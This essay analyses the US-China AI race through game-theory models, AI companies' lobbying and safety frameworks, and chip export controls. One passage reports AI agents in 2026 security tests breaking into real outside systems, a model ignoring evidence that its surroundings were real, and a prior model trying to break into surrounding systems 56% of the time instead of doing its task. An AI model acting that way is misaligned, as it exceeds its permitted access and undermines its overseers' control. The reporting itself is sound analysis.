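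In this model, a country should race if its rival is racing, however large c is. This follows from the assumption that one racing country brings the whole cost and a second adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues accept that changing this assumption could change the result. In the example, if a second racer added a cost of more than 2, holding back would be better even against a racing rival. An accident could start in either country, so two careless programmes are presumably more dangerous than one. The assumption therefore makes the case for racing look stronger than it is.

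Other models differ on how much danger would stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race and release their systems early no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that the threat from a stronger rival is immediate while the danger from badly aligned AI comes later. In this model, each country cuts its alignment work to the minimum.

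*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation could become possible when the model includes risks that build up over time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. None of these models can show how dangerous AGI is. Modelers have to assume a level of danger, and that assumption largely determines their results.

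The timing of AGI matters as well. In another version of the RAND model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it through many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Mutual restraint is stable if

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\left[(0.5 - x)(A - B) - c\right] < C - F$$

where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. C is what each country earns per round in the meantime if both hold back, and F is what a country earns if it speeds up alone. With the low cost from the example, the bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, C − F has to be more than about 0.11. If the chance is 50%, it has to be more than 1, which is nine times as much.

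Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. This is a difficulty for Aschenbrenner's plan, which leaves the deal with China until very late. Cooperation between two countries in the early years also doesn't show that they will continue to cooperate later.

### How much time a race uses up

A race also leaves less time to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Developers can handle AI safely only up to some level of capability, which safety research gradually raises. Developers who are racing spend fewer months at each stage, so they have done less safety research by the time they reach the next one. They may also be unable to stop when they can see danger ahead.

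*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which three competing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three follow the shared rule that is best for them as a group, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Most of the danger when they race comes in the last three months, when the AI is most capable and improving fastest.

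The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 4% is only as reliable as those guesses. The comparisons between policies are more useful. Making every lab spend a quarter of its compute on safety, instead of a twentieth, would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, because the labs could still race. One lab slowing down alone also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan is writing about companies, but governments are reluctant to slow down alone for the same reason.

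There is one real safety argument for speed, and Gan's model helps to explain it. Gan separates the danger of having a powerful AI model in use from the danger of training a stronger one. If every AI model were equally dangerous and training added no danger, slowing down would only lengthen the time people were exposed. Someone who thinks that the years just before superintelligence are the most dangerous, and that a well-aligned superintelligence would end the danger, could want to get through those years quickly.

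But that depends on the superintelligence being well aligned, and Gan's model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists. If it continued after that, hurrying would start a longer period of danger sooner, with less safety research done.

### The security dilemma

A race could also start a war that neither side wants. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis traced the security dilemma to uncertainty. A state that can't tell whether a rival's new forces are defensive will assume they are meant for attack. If it also thinks that waiting means facing a stronger enemy later, it may decide to strike first.

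The same AI model can find flaws in a country's own software and in a rival's. Sarah Kreps points out, in her chapter in Kreps and colleagues, that governments can count missiles but can't easily see AI progress that sits in private code and data centres. Companies also set much of the timetable, so a rival could mistake a commercial decision to release a model early, or to hide one, for a move by the government.

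*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists war as one of three risks, along with the United States losing the race and everyone losing control of the AI. Because nobody can measure AI capabilities well, both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. AI also shortens the time leaders have to think, and a weaker country might let machines decide whether to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision.

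Kreps draws the opposite conclusion from similar fears. If uncertainty causes wars, she argues, the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, and countries should get through it quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, while they were deeply unsure about each other. Once it arrives, AGI could help prevent war by simulating how a blockade or sanctions would play out, so that leaders misread each other less often.

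This is a serious defence of speed, but it fits poorly with the race Washington describes. Kreps wants development to be fast and fairly open, with published test results and some way to track compute. A country that expects the winner to take everything has good reason to hide its progress, and she accepts that the more open side could be at a disadvantage. She also wrote in 2025 that full AGI was probably 15 to 30 years away. Shortening decades of uncertainty might well be worth some risk, but if AGI is only a few years away, moving faster would shorten that period by much less.

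AGI might not end the uncertainty either. If AI could improve itself rapidly, each government would still have to guess what the other's AI could do a month later. In the same collection, Miles Brundage regards speed itself as the problem because it pushes developers to cut corners.

### Attacking before it is too late

A preventive attack is one made on a rival before it grows too strong to fight. Israel carried out such an attack in 1981, when it bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. If China's leaders came to believe that American superintelligence could soon disarm them, they would have a much stronger motive to attack than either of those governments had.

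Rendall and colleagues still see several reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Political leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attacker couldn't be sure that hacking or bombing data centres would end the other side's programme. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over computers that had not yet hurt anyone.

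These reasons hold for now, but they would weaken just when the danger was greatest. Leaders would stop dismissing superintelligence if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. President Kennedy accepted some risk of nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and losing its nuclear deterrent would harm China's security far more than those missiles harmed America's. The dispute over Taiwan adds to the danger because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

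James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, but even a mistaken fear that it would not could provoke an attack. His argument is therefore reassuring only if leaders in Beijing accept it, and American officials give them reason to doubt it when they say that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

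### "The Manhattan Trap"

In late 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A few weeks later, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) made the most direct attack on that idea. It accepts the usual assumptions behind racing: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational and understand this. It then argues that these assumptions make racing a terrible idea.

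If China understands what superintelligence would do, it has a reason to attack before America finishes building it. America could avoid this danger in three ways. China might not understand what superintelligence would do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and America wouldn't need to race either. America might keep its work secret, but data centres of the size it would need would be very hard to hide. Or China might expect to win the race, but then the two countries would be so close that neither could spare any time for safety.

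Better security doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal American research, China keeps up and the race is pointless, but if they can't, China is more tempted to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that one war game about such a race regularly ended with the trailing countries going to war. A game is weak evidence, because its players are focused on superintelligence and real leaders may not be.

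The point about loss of control is probably the most important. The rapid progress that would make a short lead decisive would also leave developers little time to work out how to control the AI. An AI able to defeat every army in the world would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. Anyone who argues that a few months' lead will settle everything therefore can't assume there will be plenty of time for safety.

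The last danger is a coup at home by the few people who control the AI. A hurried and secret project would leave Congress and the public little time to prevent one.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
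| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, but its text shows that the order used here is the intended one. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine, or about 11%. With these payoffs, two governments could cooperate with very little trust, even if inspections were far from perfect.

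That conclusion depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth 3, each side would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would show restraint. And if leaders wanted to dominate the world as well as survive, they might value racing alone more than mutual restraint, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma again.

Another example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. America is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. To change its mind, it would have to be more than 90% confident that China would hold back, which is far above 11%.

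Both examples can be right, because the second counts only the risk of losing control. If racing also added a 10% chance of war or a coup, the two options would be about equally dangerous. The case for cooperation therefore requires either a fairly high estimate of those extra dangers or good evidence that China isn't secretly building superintelligence.

A supporter of racing could also question the assumption that governments either understand superintelligence or don't. Beijing might come to understand it years after Washington does, and America could use that time to get so far ahead that an attack would be hopeless. Most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, which makes this more plausible. But America would find it hard to do this quietly while its officials keep announcing that the race will decide the future of the world.

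The paper does little to weaken more cautious versions of the argument. Someone who expects a lead to bring better weapons and more exports, but not domination, rejects the first assumption, and on that view China has much less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a general technological lead from a race to superintelligence. They argue against the belief that even a short lead is decisive, which is needed to justify racing at full speed.

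### Whether talk of a race can start one

In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of an actual one. Even if nobody is racing, the talk can make governments less willing to work together on safety, encourage developers to cut corners, and persuade a rival to start racing.

The trust dilemma shows how that last effect could work. Each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a speech can change a country's behaviour just by changing its expectations. If the payoff for mutual restraint is 10, American officials would have to sound very alarming to push China's confidence in American restraint below 11%, but if the payoff is 3, a few speeches might be enough. Rendall and colleagues fear that the American story could draw China into a race.

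There are some arguments for giving speeches about a race with China. Beijing can see how much American companies spend on data centres and which chips it may no longer buy, so softer language alone probably wouldn't reassure it much. A government that faces a race also needs to tell voters why it is spending their money and restricting trade. And if China is going to race anyway, keeping quiet would only leave America less prepared.

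If Washington convinces Beijing that the winner will take everything, Beijing has more reason to keep racing. Openly declaring a determination to win might still discourage a rival. In some economic models of patent races, a company that has fallen far behind gives up, and the leader can then relax. An American lead of several years might have a similar effect on China, and the 2013 model suggests that it would also make the leader's AI safer. But a company that drops out of a patent race loses only a market and can invest its money elsewhere, while a government that expects the winner to be able to disarm it can't safely drop out.

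## How AI companies use the argument

Much of the talk about a race with China comes from AI companies, which often want something from the government when they bring it up. They may still be right about China. But a company might choose how fast to build because it fears China, or it might choose for other reasons and cite China afterwards. To tell which, it helps to know whether the company wanted the same policy before it cited China, and whether fear of China has ever led it to do something that cost it money.

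### What they asked Washington for

OpenAI has made the argument for almost as long as it has existed. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the lobbying, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. One official concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Years later, researchers had found no sign of such a project. Transformer's main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, but the article criticises both companies.

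In March 2025, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, answered the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan with 15 pages of proposals that mentioned China more than 30 times. He listed four Chinese advantages. Two were the government's ability to marshal resources and its programme of building infrastructure abroad. The other two came from laws in democratic countries, namely American state laws on AI and copyright rules that limit what companies can train models on.

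Lehane counted 781 state AI bills that year and argued that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would protect participating companies from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as those in SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before release.

Lehane wanted the government to defend the doctrine of fair use, which OpenAI relies on to train models on other people's work without paying for it. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". That is an exaggeration. Without fair use, American companies could still buy licences. They would spend more and might have less data, but that would not end the race. Lehane also asked for tax credits and loans for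 data centres, exemptions from environmental review, and quicker approval of AI tools for federal agencies.

Lehane cited DeepSeek's R1 as a sign of how close the competition had become, though he thought it at best on par with several American models. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* notes that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had been lobbying for before anyone had heard of it. Dozens of conflicting state laws might slow American companies down, but DeepSeek can't be why OpenAI first wanted to be exempt from them.

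On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Scale AI's founder Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "America must win the AI war", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*. The advertisement directed readers to a Scale AI letter, *Win the AI War*, which made five requests. Wang wrote that leading technology companies spend about 60% of their AI investment on compute, 30% on data and 10% on algorithms, while the US government spent roughly 90% on algorithms. He wanted the government to move closer to the industry's split and to spend more than China on putting AI to use. Since compute and data shared the government's remaining 10%, matching the industry's split would have at least tripled the share spent on data, which Scale AI sells to AI labs and governments.

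However, Wang's fifth request was for the government to test frontier models and develop standards for evaluating them, and he didn't treat safety rules as helping China.

The investor Marc Andreessen went much further in a 2023 essay. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes him as calling Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI". Andreessen also argued that AI has no goals and is no more likely to decide to kill people than a toaster is. If that were true, racing would not risk loss of control, and the fourth premise would be easy to defend. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* reports that he wanted AI companies to build as aggressively as they could without government interference, and open-source AI to spread without barriers. Spreading open-source AI conflicts with keeping ahead of China, where anyone can download the models too.

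Andreessen has been frank about how useful the argument is. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'* (Mollman, 2023) reports Andreessen's remark that discussions in Washington change once China comes up. In 2024 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, paid for a website urging Californians to oppose SB 1047 on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

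Meta was using the argument before ChatGPT was released. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that if the US restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, Americans would fall behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had been trying to win over the Chinese government. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race, and its head said that differing state laws would let China "surge ahead".

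The argument also appeared in the campaign for the 2026 midterm elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Transformer reports that it raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its backers have already described ordinary safety testing as helping China, so the second aim leaves the group free to oppose a wide range of policies. Meta launched two super PACs of its own, one for AI policy in California and one for candidates in other state races.

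### Nvidia and Anthropic

The leading AI companies gave the administration quite different advice in March 2025, as Meyer (2025) found in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*. They disagree most sharply about chips. Nvidia, the chip designer, called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, similarly argued that China has less reason to develop its own chips if Chinese AI runs on American ones.

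Anthropic starts from the same rivalry but wants the opposite. In May 2026 it asked Washington to close the gaps in its chip controls, stop Chinese labs from distilling American models, and speed up the use of AI in democracies. It points out that Beijing was already spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls began, so selling China more chips would not have stopped it from trying to make its own. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said that supplies of restricted American chips had a "huge, really huge" effect, and who dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. The executive had a reason to say that, since the company wanted the chips.

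Each company's position suits its business. Nvidia loses sales when the government bars it from the Chinese market. Anthropic's three requests would leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips, make its own models harder to copy, and bring it more customers.

Nvidia and Anthropic also disagree about what winning means. Nvidia's case is strongest if AGI is a long way off and the world's computing market matters most, because customers that depend on American chips could then be valuable for decades. If AGI might arrive by 2028, as Anthropic expects, the number of chips Chinese labs have before then matters much more. The severe shortage that Chinese executives describe supports Anthropic's view of the near term. But the claim that China must not win is not enough by itself to decide whether to sell it chips.

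### What they promise if a rival goes ahead

Most leading American AI companies publish a safety framework, a set of voluntary rules about the tests and safeguards models need as they become more dangerous. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include provisions about competitors.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm what the rival had done and determine that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its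 safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause drew criticism when it appeared, as Fortune (2025) reported, but its conditions are fairly demanding.

Another part of the framework may matter more in practice. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival has released a dangerous model, OpenAI's own model adds less to the total risk, and the group could approve it without using the clause or announcing anything.

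OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the basis of its safety work. Three months later, the company promised to update the framework for more capable models.

Anthropic changed its rules more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote, reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, about what might happen if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

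Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic accepts that this situation "has not yet arisen".

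Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, and both depend on its competitors. They apply to models that could replace its whole research staff or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

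The first promise is a company's version of keeping a lead and using part of it to work on safety. But neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and careless about safety. That is the most likely situation, because China is only slightly behind and some companies, including the American company xAI, score poorly on safety. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" even then, and in April 2026 it added a note that it remains free to pause.

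Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. One critic, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, argued in the original post that earlier versions already left room for changes if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepted, though, that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression.

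Google DeepMind has the vaguest clause. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, last updated in April 2026, warns that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The same sentence was in the September 2025 version, and the company had already described security as a collective-action problem in a February 2025 post about an earlier version. The clause gives the company a reason not to take on the burden of a safeguard alone, though it doesn't openly permit the company to relax anything. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, finds that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

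| Company | When the clause matters | What the company may do | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Lower its own requirements in that area | It must announce the change, add no meaningful risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic | A rival is close behind and has not shown that it has contained the risk | Continue without delay | It may still choose to pause |
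| Google DeepMind | Other companies do not adopt similar safeguards | Not stated | Not stated |

None of these clauses names a country, so a careless American company would affect them just as a Chinese one would. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulation. An American law could force xAI to be more careful, which would let Anthropic slow down, but it couldn't do the same to DeepSeek. China would therefore matter most to these clauses if American companies were already under common rules, and some of them have used China as a reason to oppose such rules.

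### Signs of haste

Evidence of hurried testing is patchy, because companies choose what to disclose. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that when OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it was relying more on automated tests to speed up product development, though it kept some testing by people. Under the framework, every new frontier model goes through the automated tests, while the safety group can request slower studies by experts. The rewrite also removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI must test for, leaving it to the company's usage rules and monitoring.

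In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of early tests three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as getting it to reason step by step. It then allowed itself six months between rounds instead of three, which looks like a weaker rule, but it said the shorter deadline had led to rushed, lower-quality tests.

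The more serious evidence came in the summer of 2026, when models from several American companies broke into real outside systems during security tests. AI agents in OpenAI's tests compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the incident, which means it had protected its test environment less well than its products. OpenAI also acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which models could use tools.

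Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. In its September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It also blamed the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Google and Meta confirmed similar incidents.

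These accounts don't show that hurry caused the failures, and people also make configuration errors when they have plenty of time. But similar failures at four companies within months suggest that their models' capabilities had improved faster than their precautions, as one would expect in a race against any rival.

OpenAI's response is evidence that it was not simply reckless. It stopped some of its training for two weeks, held back its largest planned run for longer, and added a new monitoring system that uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. The delay affected the development and release of Astra, its next model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gave models a chance to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. The previous model, without the safeguards on OpenAI's products, tried to break in 56% of the time, and Astra never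 did. OpenAI had been working on Astra's alignment in several ways, so it is hard to say how much the extra weeks helped.

### Whether the real race is among American companies

Critics think China is mostly a distraction from a contest between American companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" racing for market share and investors' money. He believes Dario Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion, and Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

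The race model of Armstrong and colleagues strengthens this criticism, because in the model the leading team's level of caution depends on how close the next team is. The team just behind an American leader is usually another American company. Anthropic warns that if Chinese labs caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models faster and with less care. It doesn't explain why competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wouldn't already have the same effect. A longer lead over China would do little to reduce the pressure that American companies put on each other.

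The companies can reply that sincere belief and commercial interest often coincide. A company that thinks careful developers should be at the frontier needs customers and investors to stay there. A medical company can want both to cure a disease and to make money from the cure. Even Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China are true believers with legitimate concerns.

But this reply could excuse almost any profitable decision, so it is more useful to look at decisions that hurt a company commercially. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon contract, but not because of China. OpenAI's pause also hurt it commercially, and neither of its announcements about the pause mentions China. But when the companies lobby, they mention China constantly and mostly ask for things that would make or save them money.

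The public record therefore suggests that fear of China affects what companies ask of the government more than when they train or release their models, though it could still influence decisions they don't explain in public. OpenAI's pause is hard to reconcile with a belief that a short lead would be decisive. A company that believed this would have seen even a few weeks' delay as a serious risk, but OpenAI presented the delay as the responsible thing to do.

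## How the argument shapes American policy

American officials have cited China to defend limits on chip sales, faster construction of data centres and light regulation of AI. Each of these policies also has backers who would want it even if China had no AI industry. Lobbying, revenue and ordinary diplomacy often explain the timing and details of a decision better than competition with China over AI does.

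### The chip controls

The export controls of October 2022 predate the public debate about AGI, and the official reasons for them were mainly military. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), published in the Federal Register, cites China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, as well as human rights abuses.

Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said he expected computing, including AI, to be one of a few technologies that would matter most over the next decade. The United States had aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips, but Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". That goal makes sense whether or not anyone builds AGI, so AGI became an extra reason for a policy that already existed.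 Sullivan later said on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* that Biden's approach had been to "compete like hell" while keeping the competition from turning into conflict.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, scores each chip by its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The 2022 limit was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Since then, Nvidia has redesigned chips to fit the rules, and the government has revised the rules in response.

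| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Fast chips with fast links need a licence. Nvidia designs the H800 for China, with slower links. |
| October 2023 | The limit no longer depends on link speed, which blocks the H800. Nvidia designs the H20, which is poor at training models but good at running them. |
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for the H20, which in effect bans it. |
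| August 2025 | The government lets H20 sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of the much more powerful H200 case by case. |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips abroad by Chinese companies. |

The largest relaxation was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It made chips scoring up to 21,000, more than four times the original limit, eligible for sale to China, though Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were still too powerful to qualify. Sellers had to certify that the sales would not delay American customers' orders, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. Sellers could ship no more than half as many units of a product to China as they shipped to customers in the United States.

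BIS called the change necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. But it had other causes. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that it followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The government also collected a 25% tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, entered the United States on their way to China. Collecting the money on import avoids an export tax, which the American constitution forbids. JD Supra's legal analysis *A Mixed Bag of Chips* lists profit and more chipmaking in America among the aims.

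### Why the same argument supports selling and withholding

BIS loosened the rules to protect American leadership in AI, then tightened them ten months later to protect national security. The claim that China must not get ahead can support both decisions, because people disagree about what America should be ahead in.

Nvidia wants America to lead the world's computing market and Chinese companies to depend on American chips. In April 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Those who want to withhold chips care more about America's lead in compute, which every H200 sent to China reduces.

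Beijing then upset both theories by restricting imports. Within hours of the January announcement, Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) cited David Sacks's statement that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing American strategy. The first chips did not arrive until August. By then, Chinese-made chips were taking over the market, James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In November, about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the refusal to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 chips each. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China without explanation.

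Selling American chips to China can't make it dependent on them if Beijing refuses to become dependent, which is a serious problem for Huang's case. But the stockpile in the Hong Kong warehouses also weakens the claim that Beijing is racing to AGI. Amodei estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, and the warehouses held roughly 12 times as many. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought AGI would decide the future of the world, would probably have let the chips in.

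Other explanations are possible. Beijing may worry that Washington could cut off supplies or hide something in the chips. It may also have known that its companies could rent similar chips elsewhere.

### Rented chips

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around existing limits by renting chips abroad.

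According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Compute is "significant" if the chips' combined performance score exceeds 12 million. An H200 scores 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips it takes to train a frontier model.

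When data centres are linked to work as one, BIS counts their chips together. An operator could still spread a Chinese customer's chips over many separate sites, but that would make them much less useful for training a large model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS now also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying American companies there are exempt, which favours American cloud companies over local competitors.

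Amodei said in an early-2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that he was less worried about rented chips than exported ones, because the United States can cut off access to rented chips at any moment. But he noted that a Chinese company would keep any model it had already trained on them, and he wanted large-scale renting to stop eventually.

The critic in The Cairo Review doubts the military case for such limits, arguing that no government would let companies with military links send sensitive data to a foreign cloud service. That seems right, but it doesn't address the fear that an ordinary Chinese company will train AGI on rented chips. The original controls relied mostly on the military case, but the rental rule makes more sense as an attempt to slow Chinese AI in general.

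A scandal strongly influenced the rule's timing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal surrounding Huang, who had stepped down days earlier. Investigators were examining whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, had helped smuggle chips to China. Huang had had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, who US officials allege is a Chinese spy. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

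The same rule also formally scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's officials had issued in January 2025 and Trump's had never enforced. This removed a specific export classification for the trained parameters of AI models. Export licensing wouldn't prevent theft, but it is still an odd control to give up if the main fear is that China will obtain AGI, since a finished model would be worth far more to a Chinese lab than rented chips.

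### The bills before Congress

Congress was about to go further in December 2026. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes, contained three bills on exports. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Blackwell for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act, as its sponsors introduced it in 2025, would require advanced chips to report their location, which would make smuggling harder. The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines, such as those made by the Dutch company ASML.

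A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the same annual bill. Supporters could make the same argument about China then, and the difference this time was mainly political. Huang, who had returned to Nvidia by then, testified to the Senate on 3 December, and lawmakers from both parties asked whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. On the same day Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

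### Whether the controls slow China down

The best evidence that the controls work is that Chinese AI companies complain about them and pay to rent or smuggle the chips they can't buy legally. According to unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres.

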